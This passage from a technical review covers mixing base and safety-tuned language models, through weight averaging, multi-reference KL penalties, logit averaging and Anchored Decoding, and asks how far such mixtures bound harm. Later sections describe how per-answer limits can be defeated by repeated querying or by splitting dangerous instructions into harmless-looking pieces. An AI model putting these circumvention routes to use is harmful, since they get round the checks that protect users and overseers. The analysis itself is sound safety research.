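Wang and colleagues compared BACo with the tuned model on GSM8K at similar levels of success, including a Pass@10 of about 90%, and found that BACo's solutions were more varied. Because the success levels were similar, the extra variety didn't come with a higher chance of a correct answer. It may consist of different ways to write the same solution.

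In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, kept rising as training continued, but Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct, peaked early and then fell.

Both can happen at once because an average hides differences between problems. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first solves 99.9% of the problems and the second still solves only 50%. Dang and colleagues found that longer training made models behave more like the second, repeating a single line of reasoning for each problem.

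Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint largely fixed this. The merged model had a higher Pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early one. When the researchers used a reward model or a majority vote to choose among sampled solutions, the merged model did 5–7% better on the MATH500 benchmark than the late checkpoint. Reinforcement learning that started from the merged model also reached higher accuracy with less data.

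Dang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty keeps equally good answers in the same proportions as in the starting model. This is because the optimum multiplies the probabilities of equally good answers by the same factor. If the reference makes one good approach a thousand times rarer than another, the optimizer won't correct the imbalance unless the score favours the rare one.

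This is the best evidence here that an intermediate model can be a better starting point for optimization. But Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of two checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't test mixing the logits of a raw base model and its instruction-tuned version. It also tells us little about very rare answers, because they estimated each problem's success rate from 100 samples. If the true rate is one in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that no sample is correct and the problem counts as unsolvable for every k.

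Pass@32 corresponds to a quantilizer with q of about 0.03. The experiment on borrowed reasoning by Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues used at most 16 samples, or q of about 0.06, and BACo's Pass@10 corresponds to q = 0.1. A developer using q = 0.01 would need new measurements.

### Harm along the same path

Hu and colleagues also measured safety at each λ using ToxiGen, where a higher score here means safer. Gemma-3-12B scored 43.2% at λ = 0 and 86.4% at λ = 1. About two thirds of that improvement came between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1, as the score was still 43.3% at λ = 0.5 and only 58.2% at λ = 0.9. Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.8% at λ = 1 but 58.1% at λ = 0.9, slightly below its base model's 60.3%. The merges with the best accuracy on MMLU-Pro were therefore about as unsafe as the base model by this measure.

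The paper states that no merged model is less safe than the base model, but its figures contradict this by a small margin. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base model on ToxiGen. WMDP tests whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make weapons, but not whether it would help someone who asked. The base model answered 60.8% of the WMDP questions correctly, and the merge at λ = 0.7 answered 62.5% correctly.

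ToxiGen may not measure harmful writing here either. Hu and colleagues describe it as a test of generated toxicity, but in the standard version in their evaluation software, a model classifies statements as hateful or not. Gemma's score is nearly constant from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, as it would be if the model always gave the same answer. If the researchers used this version, the sharp drop shows that the model became worse at recognizing hateful statements, and the effect on what it writes is still unknown.

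*ALIGNBEAM* includes a more direct test, which counts refusals as the weight on a tuned model increases. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the tuned model was a smaller Qwen model.

| Weight on tuned model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench-Hard) | Ambiguous requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6% | 15.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.10 | 38.0% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 75.8% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
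| 0.50 | 91.0% | 20.2% | 24.4% |
| 0.75 | 90.4% | 19.2% | 24.0% |

As the weight increases, refusals of harmful requests rise much faster than refusals of harmless ones, and most of the gain comes by a weight of 0.25. Safety training accounts for only part of the gain, because the method also follows three possible openings and has a judge model pick the safest answer. When the researchers replaced the tuned model with its base version at a weight of 0.5, the system still refused 69% of the requests in AdvBench, the larger of the two harmful sets. It refused 94% with the tuned model, and Llama alone refused 17.5%.

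The researchers also mixed Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version at equal weights of 0.5 and tested the mixture on two sets of harmful requests. A judge found 99.6% of its answers to AdvBench safe, compared with 52.5% for the base model and 99.8% for the tuned model. On HarmBench, 97.0% of the mixture's answers were safe, compared with 49.1% for the base model and 95.2% for the tuned model. The mixture was therefore about as safe as the tuned model, although the method mixes only the first few tokens.

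But it averages probabilities instead of logits, and it builds these openings from the most likely tokens instead of sampling them. Suppose the tuned model begins a refusal with "I" 95% of the time, and the base model begins a harmful answer with "Sure" 60% of the time. With equal weights, "I" has a probability of at least 47.5% and "Sure" has about 30%. Always choosing the most likely token avoids "Sure", but sampling would produce it about 30% of the time. Sampling from a reference distribution built this way could therefore be much more harmful than these results suggest.

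## Training against a mixture of reference models

A developer can also use a mixture during training, by penalizing the new model for drifting from both the base model and the tuned model rather than from a single reference. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* that this is the same as using the geometric mixture of the two as the reference. The mixture is sequence-level, meaning it rescales once over all possible answers, and the training program never has to compute it.

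### Two penalties make one reference

Write Q for the model in training. Give its KL divergence from the tuned model a weight of λ and its divergence from the base model a weight of 1 − λ. Both divergences are averages under Q, so their weighted sum is a single average:

(1 − λ) × KL(Q ‖ P0) + λ × KL(Q ‖ P1) = average under Q of log [Q(y) / (P0(y)^(1−λ) × P1(y)^λ)].

The denominator is the geometric mixture before rescaling, which equals Z × Pλ(y). Since log Z is the same for every answer, it comes out of the average:

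(1 − λ) × KL(Q ‖ P0) + λ × KL(Q ‖ P1) = KL(Q ‖ Pλ) − log Z.

The combined penalty reaches its minimum, −log Z, only when Q = Pλ. Z is never above 1, so this minimum is never negative. In the locked car example with λ = 0.5, the combined penalty is 1.78 for the base model, 0.54 for the tuned model and 0.49 for the mixture.

Subtracting β times the combined penalty from the expected reward therefore gives

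expected reward under Q − β × KL(Q ‖ Pλ) + β log Z.

The last term doesn't depend on Q, so the best Q is Pλ(y) × exp(r(y)/β), rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. The argument works for any number of references whose weights add up to one.

λ is therefore the tuned model's share of the total penalty weight, β. A developer who puts a weight of 0.15 on distance from the base model and 0.05 on distance from the tuned model is using β = 0.2 and λ = 0.25. Both penalties depend only on distance, not on harm. The implicit reward of tuning is s = log(P1/P0), and the optimum is proportional to P0 × exp(λs + r/β). Adding the tuned model as a second reference thus has the same effect as adding a bonus of βλs to the reward, and s is high for outputs that tuning favoured.

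### Training without the normalizer

Nobody can compute Z directly, but training doesn't need it. To estimate an ordinary KL penalty, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows in code, a program samples an answer from the model in training, scores its tokens under that model and the reference, and adds up the differences. With two references it scores the answer once more and computes

log Q(y) − (1 − λ) × log P0(y) − λ × log P1(y).

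All the samples come from Q, and the program never mixes logits. If it mixed them and penalized distance from the result, the reference would be the token-level mixture instead. DPO also avoids Z, because its loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so log Z cancels.

The algorithm published by Aminian and colleagues does use the mixture in one step. It first learns the reward from human comparisons, drawing both answers in each comparison from Pλ. Their results on how many comparisons are needed depend on this step, but the identity above doesn't.

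### The coverage assumption

In those results, the loss from learning the reward from n comparisons shrinks like 1/n when measured by the penalized objective, or like 1/√n when measured by reward alone. Both rates depend on a coverage assumption, which is that no model training might produce makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference does. A quantilizer satisfies a density-ratio bound of this kind by construction, but here the bound has to be assumed.

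For the mixture, the ratio is

Q(y)/Pλ(y) = Z × (Q(y)/P0(y))^(1−λ) × (Q(y)/P1(y))^λ.

If Q makes no answer more than C0 times as likely as the base model does, or more than C1 times as likely as the tuned model does, the ceiling for the mixture is at most C0^(1−λ) × C1^λ. Suppose a good answer has a probability of one in 1,000 under the base model and one in a billion under the tuned model, and training should raise it to 1%. The ratios are 10 and 10 million, so at λ = 0.5 the mixture's ceiling may have to be as high as 10,000. The assumption is hardest to meet for the answers that a developer hopes to recover by mixing in the base model.

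Aminian and colleagues mostly use a local version, which covers only models within a fixed KL divergence of the mixture. Limiting the divergence doesn't by itself supply C, since the ratio can be enormous even when the divergence is small. The 1/n bound also has large constants. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.2 and C = 1,000, it is about 35 million divided by n, times a logarithmic factor, so it takes tens of millions of comparisons to become informative. The bound covers only errors that more comparisons would fix. If the people comparing answers overlook some kind of harm, the learned reward won't account for it, however large n is.

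The paper also has a remark on choosing the weights, which is to pick those that make the optimal value of the objective as high as possible. With two models that value is

β × log Σ P0(y)^(1−λ) × P1(y)^λ × exp(r(y)/β).

This is a convex function of λ, so its maximum between 0 and 1 is at one of the endpoints. The rule would therefore always yield the base model alone or the tuned model alone. A developer who wants a mixture for its coverage or its safety has to set λ another way.

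One of the two references can change during training. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He et al., 2026) regularizes towards both the initial model and the current one. If both penalties are KL divergences and every round reaches its optimum, repeated rounds converge to the same result as a single KL penalty of strength β(1 − λ) towards the initial model, where λ is the weight on the current model. At λ = 0.5 this halves the effective penalty, and a density-ratio bound of 100 after the first round becomes 10,000 in the long run.

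### Harmonic and arithmetic references

An earlier method used the same two penalties but ended up with a different reference. Le, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, wrote that an exact solution was hard to derive because KL divergence is nonlinear. In the appendix to their 2024 preprint, they replace the weighted average of log ratios with the log of the weighted average, which is never smaller. The optimum of this substitute has the weighted harmonic mean as its reference:

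1 / ((1 − λ)/P0(y) + λ/P1(y)), rescaled.

With λ = 0.5, the three kinds of average give these references in the locked car example:

| Reference | Smash | Call | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 33.4% | 48.7% | 17.9% |
| Geometric | 5.7% | 69.0% | 25.4% |
| Harmonic | 0.7% | 72.6% | 26.7% |

The harmonic mean is low whenever either model gives an answer a low probability. With equal weights, it is at most twice the smaller probability before rescaling. This helps suppress harmful answers but hurts coverage. For example, if an answer has a probability of one in 1,000 under the base model and one in a million under the tuned model, the geometric mean gives it about 16 times as much weight as the harmonic mean does.

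The arithmetic mixture appears when the penalty runs the other way. Aminian and colleagues also analyse the forward KL divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), which averages the log ratio under the reference instead of under Q. The weighted sum of the two forward divergences equals the forward divergence from the arithmetic mixture plus a constant. Training can estimate this penalty by sampling from P0 and P1 separately. The optimum is

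Q(y) = β × P(y) / (c − r(y)),

where P is the arithmetic mixture and the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one.

Aminian and colleagues note that this version promotes diverse outputs, because Q has to keep some probability wherever the reference has any. If rewards run from 0 to R, every answer keeps at least β/(R + β) of its reference probability. There is no comparable limit on how much an answer's probability can increase. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, all other answers have a reward of 0, and β = 0.1. At the optimum, that answer has a probability of 90% under the forward penalty and about 2% under the ordinary penalty. The forward version therefore gives very little protection against an answer that the reward wrongly favours.

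### Do several references help?

The experiments have conflicting results, and they mostly test the harmonic version. Le and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B chat on three small preference datasets, with a Mistral model as the second reference. Strong language models such as GPT-4 had often written and ranked the answers in these datasets. With their method, the trained model's implicit reward ranked the preferred answer higher 97.2%, 97.0% and 61.3% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 93.9%, 94.4% and 54.8% for DPO with one reference.

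They also trained against the exact combined penalty, using PPO and a learned reward. This did much worse, at 67.6%, 83.3% and 50.6%, which they attribute to unstable reinforcement learning. The measure may also favor DPO-style methods over PPO, since they train the implicit reward directly.

To keep their own method stable, Le and colleagues clip the second model's log-probability to within 10% of the first model's. If the base model were the first model and gave a harmful answer a log-probability of −50, clipping would raise any lower value from the tuned model to −55, which would remove much of the tuned model's veto over that answer.

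Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with seven references at once. They tried the harmonic method, a weighted sum of separate DPO losses, and several new ways to set the weights. On a safety dataset, DPO with a single reference beat all of these methods for six of the seven references. On a general dataset with longer answers, one multi-reference variant scored slightly higher, but within the error bars, while training with the original weighting scheme crashed by the fifth batch. Training with the summed losses also crashed, so the harmonic formula can't be the only cause.

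Wu and Echarghaoui both conclude that a reference mainly keeps the text coherent and that the preference data determine the rest. That may be right for preference accuracy, but it doesn't settle much about limited optimization, where the reference has to supply rare good answers and keep harmful ones rare. Neither team measured whether it does.

### Averaging logits inside reinforcement learning

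In *Complementing reinforcement learning with SFT through logit averaging*, Gan and Zhu (2026) drop the KL penalty. They freeze a supervised fine-tuned model and average its logits with those of a model in training, usually with equal weights. The averaged model generates the answers, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares the rewards within groups of eight answers and updates only the trainable model.

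An experiment before any training compared averaging logits with averaging probabilities. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its fine-tuned version on 500 school mathematics problems.

| Weight on the fine-tuned model | Solved, averaging logits | Solved, averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 50.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 47.2% |
| 0.6 | 47.6% | 50.6% |
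| 0.8 | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 39.8% |

The top row has zeros because the original model never used the required template. One would expect the jump in the last column between 0.4 and 0.5, because the paper always takes the most likely token in its main tests. When the two models are nearly certain of different tokens, the one with the larger weight determines the choice. Sampling would make the change more gradual.

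After training, the averaged model roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.01 in all nine combinations of three datasets and three model sizes. Some of that advantage may come from the starting point. Ordinary GRPO started from the fine-tuned model, which solved 39.8% of the problems in the table, while the averaged model started at 55.6%. When the researchers used the original Instruct model as the frozen half, accuracy started much lower and never quite reached the same level. They infer that the gains came from using a frozen half that could already produce the format. These experiments don't test a raw base model as a source of rare answers.

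The averaged model is not bounded by the frozen one. With equal weights, training can produce any distribution it likes by setting

trainable logits = 2 × desired logits − frozen logits.

If the frozen model makes one token a million times more likely than another, the trainable model can learn the opposite ratio and cancel it exactly. The objective doesn't penalize this, and GRPO's clipping limits each update but not the total change over many updates. In a simplified setting where plain gradient ascent adjusts every logit freely, equal averaging is equivalent to ordinary training from the mixture at a quarter of the learning rate. The frozen model therefore sets the starting point and slows the drift, but neither effect can be used in a cost bound.

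It is also not entirely clear which model to keep. The algorithm returns the trainable half, but Gan and Zhu report the accuracy of the average. By the formula above, the trainable half alone is the average extrapolated away from the frozen model, as in DeRa at λ = 2. At 1.5B, the trainable half solved 21.0% of a 200-problem sample from the school mathematics dataset, compared with 27.5% for the fine-tuned model, and used the right format 28.5% of the time. At 7B on another dataset, it scored 88.5%, compared with 68.5% for the fine-tuned model.

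In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately extrapolate by training a model on correct text while mixing its logits with those of a weaker, earlier checkpoint, then discarding that checkpoint. This improved mathematics scores by up to 5.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Distilling the mixture into one model

The other practical design keeps the mixture fixed and trains a single student to imitate it. Zhu and colleagues mixed the logits of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with those of DeepScaleR, a version that 3,800 GPU-hours of further reinforcement learning had made more accurate and less wordy. The student started from the original model and trained for 200 steps to minimize KL(student ‖ mixture) at each token.

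| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (λ = 0) | 30.0% | 80.2% | – |
| Student, λ = 0.5 | 38.3% | 83.7% | 17.4% |
| DeepScaleR (λ = 1) | 37.5% | 85.2% | 33.9% |
| Student, λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 37.5% |
| Student, λ = 2 | 37.5% | 85.0% | 42.1% |
| Student, λ = 10 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 50.8% |
| λ = 2, one further round | 29.2% | 81.4% | 54.6% |
| λ = 2, two further rounds | 14.6% | 75.9% | 60.5% |

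The last two rows report further rounds, each of which mixes the original model with the latest student, again at λ = 2. If every student matched its mixture exactly, these rounds would correspond to λ = 4 and λ = 8. But AIME accuracy after the second round was half that of a single round at λ = 10, so imitation errors seem to build up.

The density ratio between the student and the mixture is not guaranteed to be bounded. This direction of the KL divergence also does little to preserve coverage, because it averages over what the student generates. If the student drops tokens that hold 1% of the mixture's probability at some position, the divergence there increases by only about 0.01 nats, even though the dropped tokens may include the start of a rare good answer.

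But distillation has one advantage for limited optimization. The student is an ordinary language model, so a developer can sample from it, compute the exact probability of any answer, and use it as the reference. A quantilizer's bound on harm would then be a multiple of the student's harm rate, which the developer would have to measure separately, regardless of the two original models' harm rates.

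### Why this doesn't give a quantilizer

The two-penalty identity works because KL-regularized training needs only log-probabilities of answers already sampled from Q. Best-of-N and quantilization, by contrast, need samples from Pλ itself, which a quantilizer uses to identify the best-scoring 1% of the reference distribution.

In principle, a developer could get a sampler for the mixture by training on the combined penalty with no reward, because the penalty is lowest at Q = Pλ. But it would be hard to know when to stop. The developer observes KL(Q ‖ Pλ) − log Z, and without Z can't tell how much of that is distance from the mixture. In the locked car example, a penalty of 0.54 is only 0.05 above the minimum, but the developer can't tell this from the penalty alone. Even a Q that is very close to Pλ in KL divergence may have lost some rare answers and made others too likely, which would change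 what falls in its top 1%.

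## Anchored Decoding: a logit mixture with a proven limit

With the methods so far, a developer picks a weight λ and then has to measure its effect on harm. With Anchored Decoding, the developer instead limits how far the combined model may move from a trusted one, and the program computes a new λ at each token to stay within that limit. The limit holds for the distribution the program samples from, not just for an idealized sequence-level mixture. The method comes from research on copyright, where the danger is that a model will reproduce protected text from its training data.

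### Near access-freeness

A model that wasn't trained on a novel could reproduce a passage from it only by luck. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this idea to define near access-freeness. Each protected work is assigned a safe model whose training data didn't include it. Another model is near access-free with limit K if, for every prompt and every protected work, its distribution over answers diverges from the safe model's by at most K.

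They measure this either by KL divergence or by the worst-case divergence, which is the largest log ratio of the two models' probabilities for any single answer (formally, the Rényi divergence of order infinity). Vyas and colleagues count in bits, but the limits below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

A worst-case limit of K is a density-ratio bound, since no answer can be more than e^K times as likely as it is under the safe model. Adding up over all answers that copy a protected work gives

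probability of copying ≤ e^K × probability of copying under the safe model.

This is the quantilizer's bound with e^K in place of 1/q. It works well for copyright because a safe model almost never reproduces a long passage by accident. If the safe model gives each token of a passage a probability of 1/20, or about 3 nats, then 200 tokens have a probability of about e^−599. Even at K = 300, the bound on the probability of copying the passage is about e^−299.

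A KL limit gives a much weaker guarantee. Vyas and colleagues prove a similar bound for it only if the log ratio stays close to its average for nearly all of the model's answers, and they add the probability of the exceptions to the bound. This gives no useful guarantee for a model that matches the safe one 99% of the time and copies a novel the other 1%.

### Making memorized text vanish

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would cost far too much. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data so that each work appears in only one half, and train one model on each half. The model that wasn't trained on a work is the safe model for it. For each answer, they take either the smaller of the two models' probabilities or their equally weighted geometric mean, then rescale the results so they sum to one.

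In their example, each model reproduces its own memorized text half of the time and otherwise writes from a distribution that both models share. Neither model ever produces the other's text, so both texts have probability zero under either combination, and rescaling leaves exactly the shared distribution. The normalizer Z is 1/2, so no answer becomes more than twice as likely as it was under either model.

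The two formulas differ when a text is rare but not impossible under the other model. Suppose each model gives the other's memorized text a probability of one in 10,000. The normalized minimum then gives each text a probability of 0.02%, while the geometric mean gives each 1.4%. The normalized minimum never exceeds either model's probability divided by Z, so its density ratio to each model is bounded. For the geometric mean, the only guarantee is that its KL divergence from each model is at most 2 log(1/Z).

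Vyas and colleagues also applied both formulas token by token to two 350-million-parameter language models. The combinations predicted text slightly better than the original models, and the average worst-case limit for the minimum formula was 0.228 bits per token. Over 500 tokens, this adds up to 114 bits, which allows an answer to become about 2 × 10^34 times more likely. That can still be acceptable for copyright, because the safe model's probability of reproducing one particular text usually falls even faster with length.

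### A budget for every token

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, avoid splitting the training data. Their safe model learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text, and they pair it with a stronger "risky" model that may have memorized protected works. At each token, the program finds the distribution closest to the risky model that stays within a budget k of the safe model:

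minimize KL(Q ‖ P_risky) subject to KL(Q ‖ P_safe) ≤ k.

The solution is a geometric mixture,

P_risky^(1−λ) × P_safe^λ / Z.

Adding the second divergence to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier gives the same weighted sum of two KL penalties as training against two references, and the geometric mixture minimizes that sum. The correct multiplier differs from token to token, and so does λ. If the risky model is within the budget, λ is 0 and the program uses that model alone. If the budget is zero, λ is 1. Otherwise the program searches for the λ at which the divergence from the safe model equals the budget.

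The locked car example shows what different budgets buy, with the tuned model as the safe one and the base model as the risky one:

| Budget for the first token | λ | Probability of "Smash" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.14 nats | 0.50 | 5.7% |
| 1 nat | 0.26 | 25% |
| 1.5 nats | 0.19 | 34% |
| 3.56 nats or more | 0 | 67% |

The token budgets add up to a limit for the whole answer because of the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence between two distributions over answers equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers from the combined model. If the budgets add up to at most K, the whole answer's divergence is also at most K. A budget of 0.1 nats per token for up to 200 tokens gives K = 20 nats.

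This proof works directly with token-level mixing, so the sequence-level mixture's different normalizer doesn't matter. But He and colleagues adjust both models' logits for temperature and repetition before mixing them. The limit is relative to the safe model with the same adjustments, so a developer who wants to use that model's harm rate has to measure it at those settings.

### Banking and prefix debt

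The two models agree about most tokens, so a fixed budget per token would go largely unused. He and colleagues let the program save what it doesn't spend. With a base rate of k per token, the budget for token number t is

t × k − everything spent so far − the prefix debt,

or zero if this is negative. Suppose k = 1.5, there is no debt, and the first ten tokens cost 2 nats in total. The eleventh can then cost up to 14.5 nats. Total spending after t tokens never exceeds t × k, so the limit for the whole answer still holds.

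The prefix debt can only tighten the limit, and it does so when the prompt looks like text that the risky model has memorized. For each token of the prompt, the program computes the log ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's. The debt is the average of the five largest positive values. With a debt of 6 nats and k = 1.5, the first four tokens come from the safe model alone. He et al. added this feature because they found that copying usually starts near the beginning of an answer.

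Both features improved the trade-off between copying and quality in the paper's tests. A fixed budget without banking did worse, and so did spending the budget freely until it ran out. Mixing the logits also beat a simpler rule that used the risky model whenever it fitted the budget and the safe model otherwise. The tests did not include a mixture of the two models at a constant λ, so it is unclear how much Anchored Decoding gains over ordinary logit mixing.

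### Nearly the risky model's quality

For the main experiment, He and colleagues trained TinyComma 1.8B, a safe model that shares its vocabulary with Llama 3.1 70B. They prompted the models with passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuations with the real text on six measures of overlap. They looked for settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama and TinyComma. They measured factuality as the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and used a judge model to rate fluency from 1 to 5.

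| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma 1.8B alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, at 75% or more copying reduction | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding, at 75% or more copying reduction | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 0.52 | 4.04 |

TokenSwap, the best of the competing methods, takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model and those of all other words from the large one. Anchored Decoding almost matched Llama alone on both measures. It took only about 1.1 times as long per token, because the safe model is small.

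The method also worked for five pairs of models with different vocabularies or a larger safe model, using Hayase and colleagues' byte-by-byte sampling. In a smaller check at k = 1.5, TinyComma and Llama together solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems, compared with 50.6% for Llama alone and 1.8% for TinyComma alone.

He and colleagues found that, as the budget grew, accuracy recovered quickly for biographies of famous people but slowly for those of obscure people. In one example, the combination described the South Korean singer IU as American at k = 0.1 and k = 0.5, and got her nationality right at k = 1. They explain that a large divergence between the models can mean either that the risky model has memorized protected text or that it knows a rare fact. The biography test directly measures lost coverage, but only for facts that the large model states readily, not for answers that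 it produces once in thousands of attempts.

### What a KL limit guarantees

We can calculate what a KL limit says about harm without the extra assumption that Vyas and colleagues needed. Divide all answers into harmful and harmless ones. Let s be the safe model's harm rate and h the combined model's. Grouping answers never increases KL divergence, so

h × ln(h/s) + (1 − h) × ln((1 − h)/(1 − s)) ≤ K.

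The terms h ln h + (1 − h) ln(1 − h) are never below −ln 2, and the term containing 1 − s is never negative. This leaves a simpler bound:

h ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/s).

If s is e^−100 and K is 20, the harm rate is at most 0.21, which is a weak guarantee given that the safe model practically never does harm. A worst-case limit of 20 would lower the bound to e^20 × e^−100 = e^−80, or about 2 in 10^35. The table compares the two kinds of limit, using the exact inequality for the KL limit.

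| Safe model's harm rate | K | Highest rate under a KL limit | Highest rate under a worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^−100 | 20 | 21% | 2 in 10^35 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 57% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 16% | 0.027% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.011% |

For an ordinary harm rate of one in 10,000, neither limit restricts harm at K = 20. Even at K = 0.1, the KL limit is weak and allows harm to become more than 200 times as common. A tighter proof couldn't lower these figures, because a model reaches them exactly if it raises the probability of all harmful answers by one factor and lowers that of all harmless ones by another.

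The budgets in the experiments were much larger. He and colleagues tried values of k from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, with outputs of up to 200 tokens, so the smallest limit was K = 20. They describe k = 1.5, which gives K = 300, as a representative setting with high protection. If the safe model gives each token of a 200-token protected passage a probability of 1/20, this bound allows the model to reproduce the whole passage about half the time.

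Actual copying was much rarer than this, which may be because the method spreads its budget across tokens. Suppose the risky model is certain of each next token in a memorized passage and the safe model gives it a probability of 1/20. With a budget of 1.5 nats per token, the mixture picks the memorized token about 70% of the time, so the chance of picking it 20 times in a row is below 0.1%. The theorem's limit also has to hold for a model that uses its whole budget on one early choice and then copies everything, whereas Anchored Decoding can depart from the passage at every token.

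*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) reports that Anchored Decoding leaks protected text only where its guarantee is void. The guarantee therefore holds in practice, but the safety of the useful settings may still come from how the mixture behaves rather than from the theorem.

### The worst-case version

Anchored Decoding also has a version that limits the largest log ratio at each token instead of the average. Its solution is no longer a geometric mixture. Each token gets

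the smaller of c × P_risky and e^k × P_safe,

where the program chooses c so that the probabilities add up to one. In other words, it follows the risky model but caps every token at e^k times its probability under the safe model. With a budget of 1 nat, the locked car example becomes:

| First token | Tuned model | KL version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smash | 0.2% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
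| Call | 73.0% | 55.1% | 72.7% |
| Sorry | 26.8% | 20.3% | 26.8% |

The KL version makes "Smash" 136 times as likely as the tuned model does, while the worst-case version makes it only e times as likely. The budgets also add up in the worst-case version, because an answer's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the budgets total K, no answer is more than e^K times as likely as it is under the safe model. This is the kind of bound needed to limit expected cost.

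In the copyright tests, the worst-case version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but a worse one between copying and factuality. He et al. prefer the KL version because they consider a worst-case limit too strict for copyright, which depends on the overall similarity of two works. For harm, a single dangerous answer can matter a great deal, so the worst-case version is more relevant.

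But a useful worst-case limit allows the risky model very little influence. To match a quantilizer with q = 0.01, K has to be 4.6 nats for the whole answer. Over 200 tokens, that is 0.023 nats per token, so the average token can become only about 2% more likely. The same cap applies to good answers, however common they are under the risky model.

Another way to enforce a worst-case limit is to check complete answers. Vyas and colleagues propose drawing an answer from the risky model and accepting it only if its probability is at most e^k times its probability under the safe model. If a fraction ν of draws passes, each answer's probability after this filtering is at most e^k/ν times its probability under the safe model. In a test on small images, they used a threshold of 500 bits, accepted 96.5% of draws and found no copies among 2,000 samples. A threshold of a few nats would be much harder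 to meet for long texts, because small differences between the models add up over many tokens.

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* points to an alternative whose limit doesn't grow with length. A program can draw several answers from the safe model and select one by any rule, which is a general form of Best-of-N. With 100 draws, the worst-case limit is 4.6 nats, whether the answer is a sentence or a whole book. But the program never consults the risky model while generating answers, so it can't find anything the safe model doesn't already produce. This defeats the purpose of mixing for a developer who hopes to recover the base model's rare good answers.

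### Many prompts

Near access-freeness limits each answer separately. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this protection can fail completely when someone asks many questions. His construction uses a safe model that writes only random bits. Suppose the limit is 8 bits. A model that answers prompt number n with the nth byte of its training data stays within the limit, because random bits would match any given byte with probability 1/256, or 2⁻⁸. A user who goes through the prompts in order recovers the whole dataset.

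A smaller limit only slows this down. At 0.1 bits, the model can give the correct bit of the training data about 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. A user can recover the bit by asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer. Cohen proves that the number of questions needed grows only polynomially with the size of the dataset and with 1/K, so no positive limit per answer prevents reconstruction.

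This construction is deliberately contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. He also describes an experiment on image generators in which Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi repeated a prompt and kept the image closest to a target work. This raised the rate of copying from 0.40% to 13.64% with the work's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with specially written prompts. Their implementation differed from what Vyas and colleagues analysed, so the experiment doesn't directly test the theorem. But Best-of-N also samples repeatedly and keeps the best result, so an optimizer can take the place of the persistent user in Cohen's objection.

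For harm, the objection means that a developer has to decide what counts as one output. Someone might obtain dangerous instructions in ten pieces, none of them harmful alone, and a measure of harm defined for single answers would miss this. The developer can define the measure for the whole conversation instead, but then the limits add up. Ten answers with a worst-case limit of 4.6 nats each have a joint limit of 46 nats, which allows a particular conversation to become 10^20 times more likely.

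Cohen's other construction shows how the normalized minimum can fail on a single prompt. He supposes that one model looks up a work from a description of its ideas and always returns that work, while the other model gives the work a tiny but positive probability. Every other answer has probability zero under the first model, so rescaling gives the work a probability of 100%. The normalizer Z is tiny, so the limit of log(1/Z) is very large for this prompt. Anchored Decoding avoids that particular failure because the developer fixes K in advance and the program moves towards the safe model when the two models disagree too much.

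### The tuned model as the safe one

He and colleagues suggest using their method wherever a trusted model should restrain a more capable one, and give safety policies as an example. To use it for the mixtures in this reference, a developer would make the tuned model the safe one and the base model the risky one. They didn't test that arrangement. Their main experiments paired base models with each other, and their one experiment with an instruction-tuned model used it as the risky one. The closest evidence comes from *ALIGNBEAM*, which mixed a base model with its tuned version at equal weights, but without a budget.

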